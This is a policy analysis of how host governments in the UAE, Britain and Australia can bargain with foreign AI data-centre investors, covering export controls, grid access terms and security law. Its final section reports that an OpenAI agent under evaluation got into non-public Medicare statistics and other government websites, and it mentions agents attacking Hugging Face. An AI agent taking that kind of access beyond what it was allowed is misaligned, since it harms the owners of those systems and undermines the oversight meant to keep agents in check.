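The partners do not appear to have published who is paying for what, and the cost estimates are hard to reconcile. Cabral (2026), in *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*, reports that the estimate has risen by half since early 2025. The minister seemed to mean the whole campus, but Reuters gives $30 billion as the cost of the first gigawatt. Even that looks low beside Epoch AI's typical figure of $44 billion per gigawatt, so it may leave out some of the chips. Informa Connect,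 an events company, gives an older estimate of up to $10 billion, which would pay for little more than buildings and power supply.

Only the first 200 megawatts of the campus, 4 per cent of the planned total, are close to opening. In August 2026 a Khazna executive said the company had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings within about a year of the announcement and would hand over capacity to customers before the end of 2026 (Khaleej Times, *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict*, 2026). In October El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* described the 200 megawatts as almost finished. Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) quotes officials who put the first phase at 500 megawatts, but most accounts say 200. No report published up to mid-November appears to describe the buildings as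 in service.

### What the UAE has at risk

At Epoch AI's prices, the first 200 megawatts would need about $2.8 billion for buildings and power supply and $6 billion for chips and other hardware. If American companies own most of the chips, they can remove or decline to replace them, leaving Khazna with the halls. A tenant can then push for lower rent. Suppose Khazna could charge an American tenant 12 a year for a hall, but the next best customer only 5. Before construction, Khazna can insist on 12. Once the hall is built, a tenant whose lease is ending can offer 6, and Khazna does better to accept than to rent to the other customer for 5.

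How far the rent can fall depends on who else wants the space. AI computing was scarce in 2026, so Khazna could probably find another tenant for 200 megawatts. A 5-gigawatt campus would be harder to fill. It could use a quarter as much power as the UAE currently does, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). Emirati companies would have to build power stations and transmission lines for it, and no other customer could quickly take that much electricity.

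The UAE is also an investor in the United States, with Washington as the host government, and the US government values that investment at more than $1 trillion. By March 2026 G42 had about four times as much computing capacity in the United States as at home, according to Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026). If the theory is right, Washington gains leverage over the UAE as the UAE puts this money into American buildings.

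The ownership of the campus may soon change. *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal article in the Hindustan Times, reports that Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become an American company with mostly American investors. If its new owners also acquired Khazna's buildings, the case would look much more like Vernon's, because the UAE would have less of its own money at risk and a foreign company would own the immovable assets.

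### Export controls

American export controls bar companies from sending the most advanced AI chips abroad without a licence. Under the 2025 agreement, the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* reports that G42 would keep a fifth of them and American companies would get the rest. Companies still had to apply for licences, which could take months.

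On 10 July 2026 the US Commerce Department exempted a list of approved recipients from export licensing: the UAE government, G42, its cloud business Core42, and eight American companies with their subsidiaries (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI). Everyone else in the country still needs a licence. Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026), in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, stress that both the buyer and every end user must be on the list. The UAE government's place on the list does not cover companies it owns, so a state oil company would have to apply for a licence.

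The UAE won much better terms while Khazna was finishing the first halls, about when the obsolescing bargain would predict an improvement. But Washington granted them, and the sunk capital does not seem to explain why. According to the Wall Street Journal, the UAE earned them in the war with Iran, which began in February 2026, by carrying out dozens of airstrikes, intercepting hundreds of missiles and keeping oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz. The official notice in the Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), also mentions the UAE's part in the war, along with its investments in the United States.

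Some members of Congress suspect another motive for the new rule. In January 2025 Sheikh Tahnoun and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family had recently started. The White House denies any conflict of interest. Whatever the motive, the rule depends on the UAE's relations with one administration, and the next may see the country differently.

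Washington can also reverse its decision quickly. The Commerce Department did not have to give notice or invite public comment, and the rule took effect the day the department released it. The same exemption would presumably let it remove a company from the list just as fast. G42 and Core42 are even less secure. Their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless they have become American companies by then, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), though Egan and colleagues give the date as 10 April. They could apply to keep it, but Washington would decide.

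In one respect, though, the exemption reduces Washington's leverage. Officials used to be able to ask for something each time a company applied for a licence. In *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips* (Freifeld, 2026), a former Commerce Department official said the administration would no longer have room for internal debate about companies such as G42. To use its leverage now, Washington has to withdraw permission it has already given, and eight large American companies might object.

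The UAE will need American permission for as long as it uses American chips. Informa Connect reports about 100,000 Nvidia chips for the first 200 megawatts. At that ratio, the full campus would hold 2.5 million chips, and replacing them every four years would take 625,000 a year, more than the 2025 agreement allowed for the whole country. Newer chips use more power each, so the real number would probably be lower, but the campus would still depend on large shipments every year.

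### Security terms and who obtained them

Most of the public conditions on the campus came from the American side.

| Term | Who obtained it | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to advanced American chips | UAE | United States |
| An end to AI ties with China | United States | UAE |
| Investment in Stargate's data centres in America | United States | UAE |
| A licence for any chips going to companies with headquarters in China, or for training models for them that would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence | United States | All recipients |
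| Conversion into American companies by April 2027, or a new application for approval | United States | G42 and Core42 |
| No use of Microsoft's chips for surveillance, and approval before sharing its technology with foreign governments or armed forces | Microsoft, according to press reports | G42 |

Washington got these terms because it controls an input the campus cannot do without, not because it hosts anything. The Commerce Department also keeps an export control officer in the UAE who can watch over the arrangement. Critics doubt this is enough. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told the Wall Street Journal that the UAE's help against Iran does not show it can keep a data centre secure.

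The UAE has started to talk about its own terms. In November 2026 Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the government's head of cyber security, said that companies must secure data centres "as sovereign assets from the first design drawing", and that protection must extend to every supplier with remote access (Khaleej Times, *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach*, 2026). If this became a rule, Oracle and OpenAI might have to let Emirati officials inspect how their engineers connect to the site from abroad. That would be a small burden compared with leaving, so a host should be able to get such a term. But so far it is only a speech, and the Iranian attacks had already given the government a good reason to tighten security.

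None of the terms in the table covers how a developer tests a model before release or when it must withdraw one. The full 2025 agreement does not appear to be public, so it may contain other terms.

### Three threats the UAE could make

Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher who worked on the Carnegie model, told Arab News in 2025 that the United States could withdraw or limit licences. He added that Gulf governments had leverage too, because they could freeze payments, go back to Chinese suppliers or try to seize the chips.

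The UAE could threaten to withhold some of the $1.4 trillion it has promised to invest in the United States over a decade. The pledge averages $140 billion a year, which is several times the estimated cost of Stargate UAE. American AI companies need a great deal of capital, so a credible threat would get attention in Washington. However, the UAE can only withhold money it hasn't yet spent. It cannot easily take back what it has already invested, and the US government could create difficulties for those investments. The UAE could also stop paying for chips or cloud services at home, but then the deliveries would stop as well.

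If the UAE turned to Chinese suppliers, it would gain a source of chips that Washington does not control. Khazna owns the halls, so it could install Chinese equipment in them without a foreign owner's permission. The UAE would lose its access to American chips and probably its American tenants, as well as months of work while engineers adapted software to the new hardware. Each hall would also produce less computing if the Chinese chips did less work for the same power. At half the efficiency, a 200-megawatt site would produce only as much computing as a 100-megawatt site with American chips.

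Winter-Levy said in 2025 that only the United States could then produce advanced chips at scale. The UAE's best chance to play the United States and China against each other was before it agreed to cut its AI ties with China and designed a campus around American hardware. In May 2026 its ambassador in Washington said publicly that the UAE was "not hedging", as Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026) reports. An ambassador would be expected to say this, but the country's choices so far support him. The threat of turning to China is still useful because American officials worry about losing the Gulf to Chinese companies, whether or not anyone has built a data centre there.

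Seizing the first phase's chips would give the UAE hardware that cost about $6 billion. The country is better prepared to run it than Chile was to run its mines, because Core42 already operates AI chips in several countries. But the government might not get the models, because an American operator could remotely delete them and withdraw its passwords before anyone reached the server halls. The operator would still have copies elsewhere.

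If updates ended, the chips could keep running the software already on them, though newly discovered security flaws would go unrepaired and later AI models might need newer software. Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips contain no remote off switch. Getting spare parts would be a more immediate problem, since network switches, cables and cooling pumps wear out as well as chips.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how fast the prize would shrink. It assumes that 5 per cent of the working chips fail each year and are not replaced, and that the rent a chip can earn falls by three-quarters over four years, similar to the decline in the Carnegie model.

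| Years after seizure | Chips still working | Rent per working chip | Total rental value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 95 | 71 | 67 |
| 2 | 90 | 50 | 45 |
| 3 | 86 | 35 | 30 |
| 4 | 81 | 25 | 20 |

Less than half the value would remain after two years. Chip rents have recently held up better than this, so the decline could be slower. A government that wanted the chips for its own models would care less about market rents, because an old chip can still do the same calculations. But a government that wanted to rent them out would probably earn less than the table suggests. Few American customers would stay, and American export controls also cover transfers within the UAE, so a company that bought or borrowed the seized chips could face penalties.

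The UAE would lose far more from seizure than it gained. It would lose the rest of the campus, at least as an American project, and with it most of the value of the halls it had already paid for. G42's computing in the United States would be an obvious target for retaliation. In Thomas and Worrall's terms, the government would give up a very valuable future relationship for one year's output and a plant that is wearing out. That would change only if the relationship were already over. If Washington had permanently stopped supplying chips, the UAE would have little left to lose by keeping the ones it had. Seizure is therefore more believable as a response to a complete cut-off than as a way to get new terms.

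A more practical option, which Winter-Levy did not mention, is for the UAE to interrupt the site's operations, as Libya did with Occidental's oil production. The government controls permits and visas, and state companies supply the electricity. At the Carnegie model's prices, closing 200 megawatts for three months would cost nearly $1.2 billion in revenue. Khazna might lose its rent during that time, and other tenants would wonder whether their own halls could be closed too, but the government could end the closure as soon as it got what it wanted.

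### Could investors build elsewhere?

Whether an American company gives in to such pressure depends partly on what it would pay to operate in another country. *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, finds that the total cost of building and running a 100-megawatt data centre is similar in the UAE and the United States. The United States has cheaper energy, a more suitable climate and an established data-centre industry. Its main disadvantages are higher building costs and slow permits.

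Energy is cheaper in the United States than in the UAE, which is surprising given the UAE's oil and gas. The UAE's heat probably adds to the difference. Khazna told Arab News that its sites use about 1.5 times as much electricity as their computing equipment does. An American site with a ratio of 1.2 would need a fifth less power for the same work. But electricity is a small part of the total cost of an AI data centre, so cheaper energy gives the United States only a slight advantage.

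GovAI calls its estimates provisional, because no company had yet built a data centre of 100 megawatts or more in the UAE and public figures were scarce. If they are roughly right, something other than low costs draws investors there. GovAI suggests subsidies, the hope that costs will fall, other business the investment might bring, or a fallback in case of delays at home. The estimates, like the Carnegie model, suggest that a host that costs about as much as the alternative cannot ask for much at the start.

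The comparison leaves out differences in how long large sites take to connect to the grid, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider more important than energy costs or tax incentives. If the first halls open in December 2026, that will be about 19 months after the announcement. The Carnegie model assumes 18 months for an American site with its own generators, and 11 months more than the Abu Dhabi schedule for one that waits for the grid. At the model's prices, opening 200 megawatts 11 months sooner is worth about $1 billion. A company that would otherwise have to wait for an American grid connection might accept Emirati terms that cost it up to that amount, but a company with gas turbines on order has almost no reason to.

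Building the campus in stages limits what the UAE can ask for during the long construction. The company that occupies the first 200 megawatts may have nowhere else to put its chips for a year or two, but it can still compare Abu Dhabi with Texas for the 4,800 megawatts not yet built.

### The March 2026 strikes

Data centres in the Gulf are exposed to war as well as to changes in contract terms. In March 2026, Iranian drone and missile attacks damaged two data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain run by Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli airstrikes by attacking neighbours that host American forces. AWS said that drones had hit both Emirati sites directly, causing structural damage and disrupting their power supply.

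Customers seem to have moved much of their work quickly. Less than three weeks into March, DC Byte, a research firm, told Semafor that the conflict had affected only a handful of the Gulf's 233 data centres and that operators had successfully rerouted major workloads. Yet Reuters found in September that Amazon's website still listed disruption to its cloud services in the region. Both reports can be true, because a bank can switch to servers in Europe in a few days, while a damaged data centre takes many months to repair.

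The episode supports the view that a company can often move its computing even when it loses the site and the equipment inside. It had no time to prepare, whereas a government making demands usually gives some warning. But three features of the case made moving easier than it might be in a dispute over Stargate UAE:

- The sites ran ordinary cloud services for many customers. Cloud companies design these so that customers can keep copies in several places. A developer with 100,000 of the newest chips in one place would struggle to find as many elsewhere during a shortage.
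- Only a few sites failed, so there was spare capacity for their work.
- The host governments wanted the work to continue. In a dispute, a host could forbid companies to send certain data abroad or stop them from removing chips.

Little is public about who paid for the damage. Standard property insurance usually excludes acts of war, so data centre owners need separate cover, which is likely to become more expensive after an attack. Neither Amazon's insured loss nor the new price of war cover appears to be public.

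Investors became more cautious but did not leave. A private equity manager told Semafor that interest in European data centres was stronger than expected, and analysts thought businesses would pay to keep their data in more places. Amazon's share price rose in the weeks after the attack. Khazna said all its sites stayed open and that customers wanted to know whether it was still building. In April, the Baker Institute (2026), a research centre at Rice University, expected the Gulf to remain prominent in AI despite the war.

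In April Iran's armed forces also threatened Stargate UAE in a video that mapped its location near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. Six people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the UAE was redesigning the campus. The first phase would go ahead with more protection, but the rest would probably be spread across the country, with some halls underground and perhaps a few inside mountains. Officials were considering missile interceptors, jamming equipment and blast-resistant concrete. G42 said that work was progressing as planned.

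In Vernon's account, the risk falls once the investment is running. The strikes reversed part of that by revealing, before the first hall opened, that the risk in the UAE was larger than investors had assumed. Foreign companies can now ask for better terms on the remaining phases, or ask the UAE to pay for the extra protection. Air defences and underground halls have almost no resale value, so if the UAE pays for them, it will have more capital sunk in the campus and its tenants will have more leverage when their leases end.

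## What the United Kingdom and Australia have asked of AI data-centre investors

The United Kingdom and Australia have strong courts and experienced regulators, but most of the large AI data centres promised to them are still plans. Investors therefore have little sunk capital in either country for the government to use as leverage. Britain has asked for most of its terms before construction, offering electricity in return. Australia faced an unexpected test in 2026, when an OpenAI system got into government websites about six months after the company had agreed to support a large data centre in Sydney.

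### Pledges and buildings in Britain

AI Growth Zones are areas where the British government promises data-centre developers faster planning decisions and easier access to electricity. The government named the first, at Culham in Oxfordshire, in January 2025, and later added zones in north-east England, North Wales, South Wales and Lanarkshire in Scotland. Applicants had to show that a site could support at least 500 megawatts, according to Data Centre Review's *AI Growth Zones yet to accelerate planning activity, FOI data suggests*. According to a UK government policy paper, officials can help a zone past the queue for grid connections by giving it capacity that another project has surrendered, or by reserving capacity for it at a particular point on the network.

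The investment figures announced for the zones can be misleading. In September 2025 the government said the north-eastern zone could attract up to £20 billion. A freedom of information request by the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption later showed that officials had based the figure on an estimate of how much more investment it would take to use the site's electricity supply, and that no company had committed the money. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) points out that ten large data centres in the region had received planning permission six months before the zone existed.

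The best-known project in that zone was Stargate UK, which OpenAI announced in September 2025 with Nvidia and Nscale, a British data-centre company. According to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK*, the announcement said only that OpenAI would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 Nvidia chips in early 2026 and perhaps 31,000 later. In April 2026 OpenAI paused the project, blaming energy costs and regulation, particularly the uncertain rules on training AI with copyrighted work. It had not rented the chips, and at Cobalt Park, the only site the partners had named, nobody had applied for planning permission or begun to build. Bill McCluggage, a former government technology official, told Computer Weekly that OpenAI may also have wanted to press ministers for clearer support. If so, it was using the bargaining power that Vernon thought a company has before it builds.

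In September 2025 Microsoft promised to invest $30 billion in the UK by 2028, half of it in capital spending. Part of the money was for its largest British project, a supercomputer with more than 23,000 Nvidia chips at a £2 billion data centre that Nscale planned in Loughton, Essex. *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Microsoft withdrew in October 2026, after Nscale learned that the site would not get its grid connection until the 2030s. Microsoft had agreed only to lease computing capacity there, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (2026), so it had no building to abandon. The two companies still work together in Norway, Portugal and the United States.

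| Site | Promise | Latest reported state |
|---|---|---|
| Waltham Cross, Hertfordshire | A Google data centre, part of a £5 billion investment | Running since September 2025 |
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | A public supercomputer | Running; the state paid for it |
| South Wales zone | AI chips from Nebius at an existing campus in Newport | Agreed in 2026; the zone's first commercial commitment |
| Lanarkshire zone | £1.5 billion from CoreWeave, an American cloud company | Announced; the zone is unfinished |
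| Culham and North Wales zones | At least 500 megawatts each | No private partner by April 2026 |
| Loughton | More than 23,000 chips for Microsoft | Microsoft has left; Nscale still intends to build |
| Cobalt Park, near Newcastle | Stargate UK | Paused; about 35 megawatts of other capacity is running |

An electricity shortage explains the delay at Loughton but not the one at Culham, where the closure of a fusion experiment freed a large supply. Councillors in South Oxfordshire still approved only one relevant application in 2025, after five in 2024 and eight in 2023. Andrew Lloyd of Search Acumen, the property data firm that analysed the figures, thinks developers may be waiting for firmer policy and customers before paying to apply.

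Ofgem, the energy regulator, has proposed charging large data centres between £237,500 and £712,500 per megawatt when they accept a grid connection offer. A 100-megawatt project would pay roughly £24 million to £71 million. Ofgem would return the money once the site had power and keep it if the developer left the queue early. A developer that pledged to build would therefore risk losing money before construction, though at most about 7.5 per cent of an average project's cost. The charge would give the government no leverage over a running site, because the developer would already have its money back.

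### Terms in exchange for electricity

The UK government says Britain needs 6 gigawatts of AI data-centre capacity by 2030, about three times the capacity of all its data centres today. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), published with the October budget, presents this expansion partly as a way to gain influence. It argues that countries able to host data centres will "help shape the future of AI", and that domestic capacity would give Britain more options if computing became scarce worldwide.

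The projects announced so far give this argument limited support. Stargate UK and Loughton would each have rented American chips to an American company, leaving the government in control of little more than the buildings and their power supply. Ministers seem aware of the problem. The AI minister has said that the build-out should not serve "foreign firms and foreign billionaires" (Collins, 2026, *UK considering forcing data centers to invest in local communities*), and the Treasury wants developers to favour British suppliers and help British companies develop AI hardware.

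The Covenant contains five tests, on energy costs, local investment, the environment, jobs and security. The security test matters most for leverage, though its reported terms do not address safety. Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026) lists its main elements as secure computing for the health service and other public bodies, cyber defences above the legal minimum, and sharing information with the government and its National Cyber Security Centre. ITPro's *Data Centre Covenant* reports that operators should also plan with their suppliers for disruption and join exercises that rehearse giving essential services priority.

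The tests are not law, and the government requires only "strategic" sites that want its help to meet them, though it encourages every data centre to do so. It has not yet defined "strategic". In return, these sites receive priority for a grid connection and, where necessary, permission to generate their own power, according to CNA's *UK's Healey offers grid access incentives for critical data centres*. Walter Kulvik, a lawyer at Simmons & Simmons, told ITPro that most developers already work under similar principles, so the tests may change little at the bigger sites.

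Even so, getting power early could be worth a great deal. Suppose a 100-megawatt British site has the same $10 billion value as the American one in the Carnegie model, and priority connects it to the grid three years earlier. At a discount rate of 6 per cent, the developer gains about $1.6 billion. It should accept any terms that cost less, unless another country can offer power just as soon.

Contrary to Vernon's prediction, the government's bargaining power here is strongest while the company is waiting for an electricity connection. An operator that already has a connection gains nothing from a better place in the queue, and the Treasury only "strongly encourages" existing operators to report annually on matters such as energy and water use.

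Officials could preserve some leverage by writing the security terms into a document that stays binding after the site is connected to the grid. Planning agreements in England, for example, bind later owners of the land as well as the original developer. Ministers would also have leverage until the grid connection arrived if they could withdraw permission to run the site's temporary generators. BCLP's *The UK Government’s Data Centre Covenant Explained* (2026) reports that the government will review and update the tests. A cautious investor will want to know whether the updated tests would apply to sites that qualified under the old ones.

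### The agreements with AI companies

The UK government has signed memorandums of understanding with several AI companies, including Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI that July. Neither document is legally binding. Both companies agreed to help public services use AI and to work with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. OpenAI also agreed to explore investing in infrastructure, possibly in the Growth Zones.

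Neither memorandum makes the investment conditional on the safety work, or makes anything else conditional on the investment. This reading fits OpenAI's behaviour in April 2026, when it paused Stargate UK but a spokesperson told ITPro that the company was still delivering on its commitments under the memorandum to bring AI into public services (*OpenAI hits the brakes on Stargate UK infrastructure project*). The Institute had also begun testing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2024, before either company had signed or planned a large British data centre. The companies must therefore have other reasons for cooperating, perhaps the quality of the Institute's tests or a wish to influence future regulation.

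Companies that build or fill data centres have mostly published sums of money, numbers of chips and benefits for local people. In Lanarkshire, the benefits include a £543 million community fund, according to a UK government press release. The commercial contracts are private, and no published agreement with an investor appears to contain a binding security or safety term that depends on the investment.

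The choice of terms may reflect whom ministers talked to. Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out* found that 84 per cent of ministers' meetings with outside groups about data centres between July 2024 and June 2026 were with businesses or their trade associations. Ministers met two community groups, in both cases after choosing the group's area as a zone. The organisation wants a pause on new sites, so it is not neutral, but its findings come from records of meetings. Those records don't show what ministers asked for.

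### What British law can require of a running site

Once a data centre is running, the UK government has to rely on general law. In September 2024 it designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, alongside power stations and water systems. The status gives operators more help from the security services in an emergency, but by itself it imposes no obligations or penalties.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would add the obligations, was still not law at the end of November 2026. The House of Commons considered the House of Lords' changes on 24 November, and the Lords were due to return to the Bill on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Many of the duties will start later still, because ministers must first pass detailed regulations, as Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres* (2026) explains.

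The Bill covers data centres with at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment, or 10 megawatts if a company uses the site only for its own needs. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* notes that it applies to both foreign and British operators, and that Ofcom, the communications regulator, will supervise them. Operators would have to manage risks to their systems, report a serious incident within 24 hours of discovering it, send a fuller report within 72 hours, and tell affected customers. Ministers could also issue directions to protect national security, according to BCLP's *Meeting the cyber security challenge*. The Bill as introduced requires these directions to be necessary and proportionate.

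Under the bill as introduced in November 2025, the maximum fine for a serious breach was £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. The maximum for defying a national security direction was £17 million or 10 per cent, again whichever was higher. For a company with sales of £200 billion, 4 per cent is £8 billion, more than the value of a 100-megawatt site in the Carnegie model. For an operator with sales of £50 million, the maximum for a serious breach would be £17 million, about a third of a year's revenue. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, but the formula does not depend on how much the company has invested in Britain. The investment matters mainly for enforcement, because a court can reach the property of a company with a British site.

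These duties will apply to sites that companies built before the Bill existed, so they change the terms after the capital is sunk. But they are poor evidence of hold-up, because they cover British and foreign operators equally, and anyone who built after September 2024 could have expected them.

The rules generally apply to whoever provides the data-centre service, meaning the building, power, cooling and security. A frontier developer renting chips inside would not have these duties unless it also provided a service that the rules cover. But in October 2026, the government proposed a clause aimed at AI itself. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the clause would help officials find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with details to follow in later regulations.

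Commentators disagree about how strong this clause is. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, warns that ministers would gain very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Miller, in *Cyber security*, thinks it barely touches the problem, because officials could gather information only after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, such as searching websites or writing code. Both criticisms could be right, since a power can reach companies everywhere and still apply to few events. When an MP asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

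The clause's geographical reach matters more for host leverage than its strength does. If Britain can demand information from an AI company that has no data centre there, hosting one adds little to Britain's legal authority, though it might make it harder for the company to refuse.

Members of the House of Lords wanted to go further. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a "kill switch" that would let the state intervene if an AI model malfunctioned or someone used it as a weapon. The government opposed this, saying "Britain cannot simply turn AI off". Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that Lord Tarassenko proposed legal powers for the AI Security Institute. Both proposals addressed the danger of AI systems escaping control, and neither depended on where a company had built its data centres.

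The UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021 applies when somebody gains control of a company or an asset. Buyers of substantial stakes in companies in certain industries, including AI and some data infrastructure, must get approval first. Ministers can also examine other deals for up to five years afterwards. They can attach conditions, block a deal or order the buyer to sell.

Ministers have used the Act against a factory that was already running. In 2021 Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, raised its stake in a semiconductor plant in Newport from 14 to 100 per cent. In November 2022 the government ordered it to sell 86 per cent, and Nexperia sold the plant to an American company, Vishay, for $177 million. Ministers could act only because ownership had changed. They would not have that power over an American company that builds its own data centre and keeps it, though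 they might if the company later sold the data centre or leased it to a new tenant.

| Power | What it can require | From whom | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical national infrastructure status | Nothing by itself | – | None |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (not yet law) | Cyber security measures, incident reports and compliance with national security directions | Operators of data centres and some other digital services | £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover; 10 per cent for defying a direction (as introduced) |
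| The Bill's AI clause (not yet law) | Information about incidents caused by AI agents | AI companies, possibly anywhere | To be settled |
| National Security and Investment Act | Conditions on a deal, or a sale | People gaining control of a company or asset | £10 million or 5 per cent of worldwide turnover; up to five years in prison |

The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has sought safety terms in another way. On 30 November 2026 he told a parliamentary committee that AI developers should disclose risks, report incidents promptly and let independent experts check how they manage them. Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards* reports that he would use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek an international agreement on human intervention when AI systems go wrong. In that account, he did not offer or threaten anything to do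 with data centres. Earlier that month his growth minister had called them "essential infrastructure" and said that building would continue, according to Engadget's *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction*.

### Australia's expectations and its other powers

The expectations that Australia published in March 2026 are a statement of policy, so a data-centre developer can disregard them without breaking the law. They matter when a developer needs something from officials, which makes them useful mainly at the entry stage, like the British tests. They are addressed to companies planning new projects and do not appear to apply to sites already running.

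A Northern Territory case shows how unsettled the policy was. Energy North, a start-up, wanted to open a 1-gigawatt site on a remote cattle ranch in June 2028. In October 2026 the territory's environmental regulator suspended its own deadline for setting the conditions of the project's environmental assessment and said it would seek advice from the federal government, which it described as still "developing policy expectations for data centres and AI infrastructure developers". Energy North dropped its opening date, according to The Business Times' *Australian outback data centre pulls timeline after regulator stalls*. The regulator had also raised ten environmental concerns, so the missing policy was not the only obstacle.

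Binding rules on electricity may be coming. HeadTopics' *Data Centre Projects Face Cancellations and Community Pushback Across Australia* says the government has introduced rules requiring data centres to buy round-the-clock power from new renewable sources in the same state. But HeadTopics compiles other outlets' stories, and the same article reports the industry's complaint that there are no federal rules, so it is weak evidence of how far the requirement has progressed.

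Older laws give Australia more power over a running site than the expectations do. The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 covers data centres that mainly serve governments or hold important data for other critical industries. Operators must report the most serious cyber incidents within 12 hours. If an operator cannot or will not respond to an incident, ministers can order it to act or, as a last resort, authorise the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, to intervene. A site used only to train models for foreign customers might fall outside the Act.

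Australia's foreign investment law contains something close to a legal version of the obsolescing bargain. Since 2021 the treasurer has been able to reopen an approved foreign investment if a new national security risk emerges, but must negotiate in good faith before imposing new conditions or ordering a sale. Britain's Act gives ministers no such power over a deal they have already cleared on accurate information. The Australian power is narrow, however, and may not cover a foreign company that only rents computing from an Australian one.

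OpenAI's planned investment has that structure. In December 2025 OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with NextDC, an Australian data-centre company, for an AI campus at Eastern Creek in western Sydney. TelecomTV's *OpenAI teams up down under for sovereign AI* gives the value as A$7 billion (US$4.6 billion). iTnews' *NEXTDC to build AI campus and GPU "supercluster" in Sydney* reports that the site should eventually have 550 megawatts, with the first phase due in the second half of 2027. At Epoch AI's prices, US$4.6 billion would pay for the buildings and power supply for about 330 megawatts, but no chips, so the pledge cannot cover the whole campus.

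NextDC's chief executive said at the time that the project depended on planning and regulatory approval, according to VietnamPlus' *Australia kỳ vọng vào "siêu tổ hợp" trị giá 4,6 tỷ USD*. Its progress since then is unclear. There is no public sign that, by October 2026, the Sydney memorandum had become a binding contract or OpenAI had installed any chips. That month, NextDC postponed a different expansion, in Melbourne, because of concerns about energy supply.

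### The Medicare portal breach

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public statistics on a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model, which searched the internet for answers. It also got into other federal and state government websites, at least five in all. OpenAI said the agents had not reached personal health records.

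OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly listed address. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed the breach later that month and said he was deeply disappointed by the delay. On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

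*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026) and Information Age report what each side did next.

- OpenAI promised to notify affected organisations immediately in future and to keep them informed.
- It began reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, and said it would add monitoring while it trained new models.
- It told the committee that it would support a law making companies report such incidents.
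- The government set up a task force, started a review of its own computer systems and considered whether OpenAI had broken the law.
- It also considered mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, but had not announced a decision at the time of the hearing.

None of these accounts connects the breach with the Sydney project. They do not describe any minister or committee member threatening to delay the data centre, asking for terms on it or offering to speed it up, and OpenAI did not give it as a reason for its promises. No such link appears to have been documented up to December 2026. The closest connection is a separate Senate inquiry into the effects of AI and data centres on Australian communities, energy and water. According to Al Bayan's *تحقيق أسترالي مع «أوبن إيه.آي» و«أنثروبيك»*, its chair, the Greens senator Sarah Hanson-Young, asked the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to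 appear because she wanted answers about the breach and about how to regulate AI.

OpenAI would probably have made most of the same promises to a country where it planned no data centre, though ministers may have raised its planned project there privately. Its systems had attacked the American company Hugging Face in July, which had already prompted a wide review. The company had told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents, and was using around 7,000 chips to search its records for more.

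The government could have threatened to delay the project. At the Carnegie model's prices, a three-month delay to 550 megawatts would cost nearly $1 billion. That estimate assumes a company committed to the site, but OpenAI had signed only a memorandum and could look for computing elsewhere. A delay would also have hurt NextDC, an Australian company that had nothing to do with the breach. If OpenAI's work had already filled the campus, a three-month closure would have put about $3.3 billion of revenue at risk, and OpenAI would have found it much harder to leave.

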